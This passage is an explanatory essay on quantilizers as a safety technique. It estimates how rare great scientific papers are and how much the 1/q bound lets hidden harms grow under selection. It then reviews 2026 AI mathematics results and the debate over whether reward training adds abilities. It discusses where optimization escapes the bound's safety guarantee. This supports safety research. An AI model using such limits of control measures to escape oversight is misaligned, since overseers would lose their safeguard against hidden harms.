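The lognormal shape of luck is another assumption. If the share of papers with potential n instead falls as n⁻ᵃ in the upper tail, the chance of exceeding a high level is inversely proportional to that level raised to the power a − 1. A scientist with 8.8 times the median Q would then reach any high level 8.8^(a−1) times as often as the median scientist.

Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, estimated an exponent of 3.15 for physics papers. With that exponent, the one-in-a-million scientist, who reaches the target once in 145 papers, is about 110 times as likely as the median scientist to reach it with a given paper. The median scientist therefore reaches it about once in 16,000 papers.

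| Papers written by | Lognormal luck | Power-law luck, exponent 3.15 |
|---|---|---|
| A median scientist | 1 in 850,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| The whole population | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,600 |
| A scientist at the median of the top 1% by Q | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 1,200 |

If luck follows a power law instead of a lognormal distribution, great papers are more common among all scientists and the choice of author matters less. A scientist in the top 1% writes a great paper 200 times as often as the median scientist if luck is lognormal, but only 13 times as often if it follows this power law.

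The two shapes differ most for larger targets. In the whole population, a paper with ten times the target's impact (one step further on Landau's scale) would be 150,000 times rarer than the target under the Q model, at about one in 15 billion. Under the power law, it would be 140 times rarer, at about one in 1.4 million.

Evidence on the shape of the tail is mixed. Golosovsky and Solomon examined 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s and found that a lognormal fitted only those with fewer than 400 citations. The power law did better, but the 190 papers with more than 1,000 citations exceeded even its predictions. Sidney Redner's *How Popular is Your Paper?* (1998) covers 783,339 papers from all fields. Of these, 282 had more than 500 citations and 64 had more than 1,000, a 4.4-fold drop, as a power-law exponent of 3.15 implies.

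But physics may be unusual. Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, tested 2.2 million articles in 27 fields and rejected the power law in 13 of them, where most of the tails fell off faster than a power law would. The power law was clearly the best model only for physics and astronomy. In the 14 fields where it remained plausible, the exponent ranged from 3.24 to 4.69, and the power law usually described less than 1% of papers. With these exponents, the calculation gives the median scientist one great paper in every 19,000 to 450,000.

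Mixing subjects and years can also change the distribution's shape. Thelwall and Wilson (2015), in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, analyzed 20 subjects separately, using articles from a single year. They found the pure power law unsuitable even for estimating the slope of the tail. A lognormal fit some subjects best, while others were closer to a "hooked" power law, which adds a constant to the number of citations before applying the exponent. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) argues that the lognormal also holds for the most-cited 1%. The Q model's figures are probably too pessimistic for physics, but the evidence does not justify applying the power-law column to all of science.

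### Citations as a stand-in for discovery

All these figures count citations, which can be a poor measure of importance even within one field. Golosovsky and Solomon followed 89 physics papers published in 1984 that each had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008, the least cited had 40 and the most cited had 2,254. The most cited paper gave other researchers a method for calculating how atoms interact in metals. A useful method can collect more citations than a deeper result that few people need.

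Most papers are cited less as they age, but those with more than 1,000 citations kept gaining them at a steady rate, and the number in one year almost determined the number in the next. Some of the extreme tail therefore seems to reflect how attention persists, so a judge trained to predict citations would partly learn to recognise papers that become standard references.

The greatest discoveries can also lose citations by becoming common knowledge that nobody needs to cite. Golosovsky and Solomon expect this to happen to the most prominent papers. For example, physicists use special relativity every day without citing Einstein's 1905 paper.

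Six hundred citations from the *Physical Review* journals in ten years is an outstanding result, but it doesn't necessarily mean the paper made a discovery as important as relativity. A paper that important might lie well beyond the target, where the answer depends heavily on the shape of the tail.

### Persons, papers and reasoning steps

The scientist in the example is one in a million among people, but her best paper is one in 145 among her own papers and one in 100,000 among everyone's. The right value of q therefore depends on whether the quantilizer selects among people, one person's papers, or everyone's papers.

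Selecting among larger units allows a larger q but does not make the system safer. An imitator of the median scientist needs q = 1/850,000 if it selects among papers, but only about 1/30,000 if it selects among whole careers of 28 papers. With careers as the unit, the bound applies to the hidden cost of a career. If each paper has the same expected cost, a career has 28 times as much, so the limit on the total is the same.

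Applying q to each reasoning step makes it look milder still, but the factors of 1/q multiply across steps. Carey avoids this problem in his experiments by having the system select a complete policy, a rule for acting throughout a task, as a single action. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for tasks with many steps, in which the hidden cost is an unknown penalty in the reward. It shows that computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But it assumes that costs are independent, which is doubtful for research, where several harmless steps can add up to a dangerous result.

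Selecting steps also requires a judge that can score unfinished work. *Leaky Pipelines* points out that if several stages of a multiplicative process improve, the remaining ones become a severe bottleneck. A system that selects good experiments and good prose but cannot score the choice of problem will do very good work on ordinary problems.

### A reliable judge and independent attempts

If one paper in 100,000 is great, it is useful only to someone who can find it. A judge that wrongly approves one ordinary paper in 1,000 would approve about a hundred ordinary papers for each great one. For most of the approved papers to be great, the judge must wrongly approve fewer than one ordinary paper in 100,000, or fewer than one in 4,200 if the papers come from the scientist in the top 1%.

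A judge with continuous scores faces the same difficulty. Suppose its errors are as widely spread as the true differences in log impact. A paper that barely makes the top one in 100,000 by score will then typically have 25 times the median impact instead of 95 times, because half of its high score comes from error. Stricter selection would raise the impact but would also use up more of the hidden-cost limit.

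The figure of 100,000 attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. Even if they are, a 95% chance of including a great paper takes 300,000. If only one draft in twenty is distinct, as with the research ideas Si and colleagues generated, 100,000 distinct attempts would take at least two million drafts.

### Difference in degree or in kind

The calculation also assumes that great work differs from ordinary work only in degree. In the Q model, every scientist draws from the same distribution of luck, so anyone can write the target paper eventually. If impact were a product of eight steps, as in Shockley's account of productivity, a scientist about 31% better than the median at each step would have 8.8 times the median Q.

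Yudkowsky makes a historical case for this view in *Einstein's Superpowers*. He felt something like worship for Einstein until he read physicist Julian Barbour's *The End of Time*, which describes the debates about space and motion that Einstein knew when he began. Yudkowsky concluded that what Einstein did "isn't magic" once one looks at how he did it. But a path usually looks easier in hindsight, and a history of the steps that worked does not show how many other physicists with the same books would have taken them.

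On the opposing view, some discoveries require one person to take a long chain of unusual steps, and many separate ordinary attempts cannot substitute for that chain. Wolf's claim that Einstein was not a scaled-up good student fits this view, as does Byrnes's argument that years of learning produce concepts a scientist did not have at the start. Suppose a discovery takes ten steps, and each makes sense only to someone who has taken all the earlier ones. An ordinary scientist who takes the right step one time in 100 completes the chain once in 10²⁰ attempts. Someone who takes the right step half the time completes it once in about 1,000. The two differ only in degree at each step, but no profession could make 10²⁰ attempts.

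The Q model does not allow for a discovery that only an exceptional scientist could make, which an imitator of the median scientist would never produce. If only one scientist in a million could write the target paper, and she did so once in 145 papers, it would be one in 145 million among all papers instead of one in 100,000.

How far into the tail a base distribution must reach depends largely on whether anyone can recognise progress along the way. If each correct step can be recognised when it appears, ordinary scientists can try each one about 100 times, publish the successes and complete the ten steps in about 1,000 attempts. If only the finished theory shows that the early steps were right, scientists have to find the whole chain at once.

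General relativity has features of both cases. Einstein worked on it for eight years and persisted with an idea whose value others doubted. But he published and lectured along the way. The mathematician David Hilbert heard him lecture in the summer of 1915, and by November was close behind him in the search for the final equations. Evidently another person could take the last steps once Einstein had explained the earlier ones. We don't know whether anyone else would have taken the first steps by then.

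If the base distribution contains no exceptional scientists, selecting from it won't produce a discovery of the second kind, however small q is. Searching outside the distribution gives up the guarantee, because a proof in Carey's account shows that any strategy that might take an action absent from the demonstrations has unbounded worst-case loss.

### The bound for each base distribution

If the judge is perfect and q equals the frequency of great papers, every paper the quantilizer selects is great, and expected hidden harm can rise by at most a factor of 1/q. The table applies this bound to the Q model's frequencies, assuming an average paper in each base distribution has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a disaster that the score omits.

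| Papers written by | Largest increase in expected hidden cost | Highest possible chance of disaster per selected paper |
|---|---|---|
| A median scientist | 850,000 times | 1 in 1,200 |
| The whole population | 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| A scientist at the median of the top 1% by Q | 4,200 times | 1 in 240,000 |

These limits apply if the score omits only harms. Carey also covers scores that omit benefits of up to some maximum c. The possible loss then grows by c × (1/q − 1). For papers from the whole population, each dollar of benefit that the score might omit adds almost 100,000 dollars to the worst case. For discoveries, this term could easily exceed the original one.

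Conditioning on excellent scientists appears to improve the limit greatly, but the comparison assumes that their work is no more dangerous than anyone else's. If papers by scientists in the top 1% were more than about 24 times as likely to cause a disaster as papers in general, conditioning would make the limit worse. Exact conditioning on the top 1% of papers could raise the average risk at most 100-fold, by the same reasoning that gives the 1/q bound. This bound does not apply to prompting, because the model may write as authors who are not in the human population.

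Better authors also reduce the computation needed. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn compares the gain from selection, which grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, with the computation required, which grows with the number itself. Selecting one paper in 100,000 gains about 17 bits, the equivalent of 17 choices between two options, and requires writing and judging 100,000 papers. For the scientist in the top 1%, selection gains 12 bits and requires 4,200 papers. A commenter suggests that developers could avoid repeating this computation by training a second model on the selected outputs, and expects the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less than whether the original distribution is safe.

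Another commenter on Jermyn's post proposes improving the base distribution gradually. The developer keeps asking for fairly good biology and trains the model on its own outputs, so that its standard for fairly good biology rises over time. If each round kept the best tenth, hidden harm could rise at most tenfold per round, but five rounds would allow the same 100,000-fold increase as keeping the best 1 in 100,000 in a single round. Jermyn grants that a gradual path might avoid a sudden switch from human-like to alien behaviour. He does not find this very reassuring, because a continuous path could also lead from an average human to a dangerous model.

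MIRI describes targeted impact, Taylor's term for a possible way to avoid the trade-off. The designer would limit the system's effects in a specified domain without requiring it to have little effect overall, which might capture more of the benefits of strong optimization without a proportional rise in harm. Jermyn could not see how this differed from the ordinary method, because the selection procedure appeared to be the same. Even if it works, someone would have to specify where a discovery may have large effects before anyone has made it, which is difficult.

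## What AI systems built on human text have discovered so far

In 2026, AI systems that began as models of human text solved open problems that mathematicians had studied for decades. After training these systems to predict text, developers rewarded them for correct answers, let them search for hours or days, and often used software to check the results. The finished system can therefore commonly produce a proof that the original text-prediction model would produce extremely rarely.

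Suppose a model trained only on human text writes a certain proof once in a billion attempts. If reward training raised the rate to one in 1,000, a checker could find the proof among a few thousand attempts. A quantilizer starting from the original distribution would need a q of about one in a billion to do the same.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Many of the tests involve problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, had listed the ten as open because he didn't know of those solutions. Some later solutions were new, but companies announced their successes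 without saying how many problems they had tried.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, fixed the problems and the budget in advance. From 652 open problems, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult. He required that a human's solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system had one attempt per conjecture, without human help, and could use up to $300 and 72 hours. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

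A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at an average cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, including failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The table covers all of Astra's attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total.

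| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) have this property, and the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was only about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could not fall below some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction if n is large enough.

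Astra's success rates were very uneven across problems. It solved two problems every time but failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others. Those failures don't rule out a small chance of success on each attempt. If that chance were 1%, all 172 attempts would still fail about 18% of the time.

Having to write proofs in Lean also lowers the scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites OpenAI's earlier disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as an example. The original proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on.

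The results were soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions from various sources, many of them from a large OpenAI release that month.

Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious about how original the solutions are. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed to an existing method, and experts need time to recognise a significant new idea. The test also supplies the problems, so it leaves out the first of Shockley's hurdles, which is thinking of a good problem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them.

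### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. The true rate may differ because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

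OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. If so, these results were not rare in the trained model's output, and finding them took little search. But OpenAI did not release the model or the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating the single-agent claim as unverified until others can replicate the results.

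About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the first failures came from a sign error, which invalidated one manuscript and two others that depended on it, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, did not vouch for the results.

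A correct proof is of little use to mathematicians who can't follow it. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. If they are right, the model did some of the problem-finding that Bloom's test leaves out. OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

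### The Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI's most famous claim involved far more search. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it does not, because a smooth outside force can make the fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time.

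About 10,000 agents worked on the solution at once. They reached it 88 hours after the first agents started, and wrote about 130 billion tokens, equivalent to 1.3 million long mathematics papers if each has 100,000 tokens. That is close to the number of papers that an imitator of the median physicist would need to write for one great result, but the agents' attempts were not independent, because they exchanged messages and built on each other's work.

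People also guided the search. OpenAI's researchers told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, the researchers gave that solution to the other agents and moved resources from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used OpenAI's Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

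Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach the agents used. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on the same problem and had already solved a version of the related problem. They accused OpenAI of using their ideas and data. OpenAI denies this and says its researchers and agents did not see their work before it was public, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

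The proof is probably right, but mathematicians have not finished checking it. Software verified a Lean version in September. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, says only that the problem has "apparently" been solved.

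Hansen's finding illustrates a general limit of such checks. Lean can verify a proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Outsiders can check even less of a later claim. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical basis. The company has not released the 1,147-page proof, which a committee of five physicists is examining first.

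### Whether reward training adds new solutions

If most of a trained model's ability is already present in its base model, a quantilizer might reach the same results by sampling and checking. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice, researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

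pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

The table shows how a comparison can reverse as k grows. In this invented example, half the problems are easy and half are hard. The base model solves an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. Reward training raises its success rate to 90% on the easy problems and 30% on two-fifths of the hard ones, but reduces it to zero on the other hard problems.

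| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 51% |
| 10 | 49% | 69% |
| 100 | 82% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found such reversals in their 2025 study of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Given enough attempts, a base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could. The base models also gave a high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training mostly made existing solutions more frequent, whereas training on a stronger model's output could add new ones.

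One objection is that a base model may get the right answer by luck. In a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Xumeng Wen and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if another model judged its reasoning to be correct too. The trained model then kept its lead even at high k. But lucky guesses do not explain the whole reversal, since Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and a program rarely passes a set of tests by accident.

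The other main reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. It solved some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, and performance at high k improved less where the base model was already good. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Fang Wu and colleagues found that trained models gained some solutions but generally lost more.

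The disagreement is partly about what it means for a solution to be "in" the base model. Without a cutoff on unlikely words, a language model gives every possible text some probability. A base model that fails 1,000 times may have a success rate of one in 10,000 or one in 10¹⁰⁰. Researchers would describe both as failures, but a quantilizer with an accurate score could find only the more likely solution.

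Both sides can also be partly right when proofs are long. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. Every step was already common in the base model's output, but no practical amount of sampling would have produced the whole proof.

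### Discovery with little or no reward training

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested base models without reward training, using a slower sampling method that favours whole answers to which the model gives a high probability. On several standard tests of mathematics, programming and science, the method nearly matched or beat reward training. This is good evidence that base models have more ability than their ordinary output suggests. However, the questions had known answers, and a method that favours probable answers would tend to discard a rare discovery.

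A better example of discovery is FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2024). They wanted a large set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each dimension and no three points in a line. A language model wrote programs to build such sets, and a computer scored each set by its size. After about a million samples, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, 16 more than the largest previously known.

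FunSearch resembles a quantilizer because it combined a model of human-written code with a separate score. But it repeatedly put the best programs so far into new prompts, so selection built up over many rounds and the 1/q bound for a single selection did not apply to the result. It also needed a problem where a computer can score solutions in seconds and improve them gradually.

Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the stages this way for its newest results. All five systems in the Erdős test started from human text, but only one solved anything within the budget, so text prediction alone does not explain the difference. Astra may have had a better base model, better reward training or both.

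### Research without an automatic check

Reward training and search both depend on knowing which attempts succeeded. TechSpot notes that mathematics and programming provide clear pass-or-fail results, and that the method is harder to apply where correctness is less clear. Mathematics also needs no new observations, because a proof follows from axioms already in the training text, while a biologist has to observe what happens in a cell.

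Even in mathematics, checking results takes a lot of work without formal proofs. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, thirty expert referees judged 39 submissions from four systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) adds that the best answers had improved, but the systems also produced a great deal of worthless text that people had to sort through.

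In research on AI itself, the results are less impressive. Si and colleagues had specialists carry out both AI-generated and human research ideas, and the ratings of the AI-generated ideas fell more afterwards. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Yutaro Yamada and colleagues submitted three wholly AI-generated papers to a workshop at a machine learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and the researchers chose which papers to submit, so this is evidence of competent work at most.

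These weaker results have at least two possible causes. Good research may be rarer in the base distribution outside mathematics, or it may be equally common but harder to recognise. Difficulty recognising good research would be a serious problem for a quantilizer, because the quantilizer could not rank excellent work highly even if its base distribution contained it.

### Strong optimization and mild selection

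The mathematical successes come from strongly optimized systems, so they don't show that a mildly selected imitator would succeed. A quantilizer's success rate cannot exceed its base distribution's success rate divided by q (the 1/q bound). Suppose mathematicians would solve problem 74 once in every 300 serious attempts. A quantilizer that selected among such attempts with q = 0.1 would succeed at most once in 30. Astra succeeded six times out of six, and a quantilizer would need a q of 1/150 or less to succeed even half the time.

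The figure of 300 is invented, but most of Bloom's problems have received much attention for decades. Any system that reliably solves one is selecting very strongly from what mathematicians do. Its training may have changed its other behaviour just as much, and the quantilizer's guarantee doesn't cover that behaviour.

Concluding that the base distribution lacks such proofs would be just as wrong. A developer could test this by giving a model trained only on human text many attempts at the same 68 problems, with the same checker. At $300 per attempt, 1,000 attempts at each problem would cost about $20 million. Even if every attempt failed, the true success rate on a given problem could still be as high as about one in 300.
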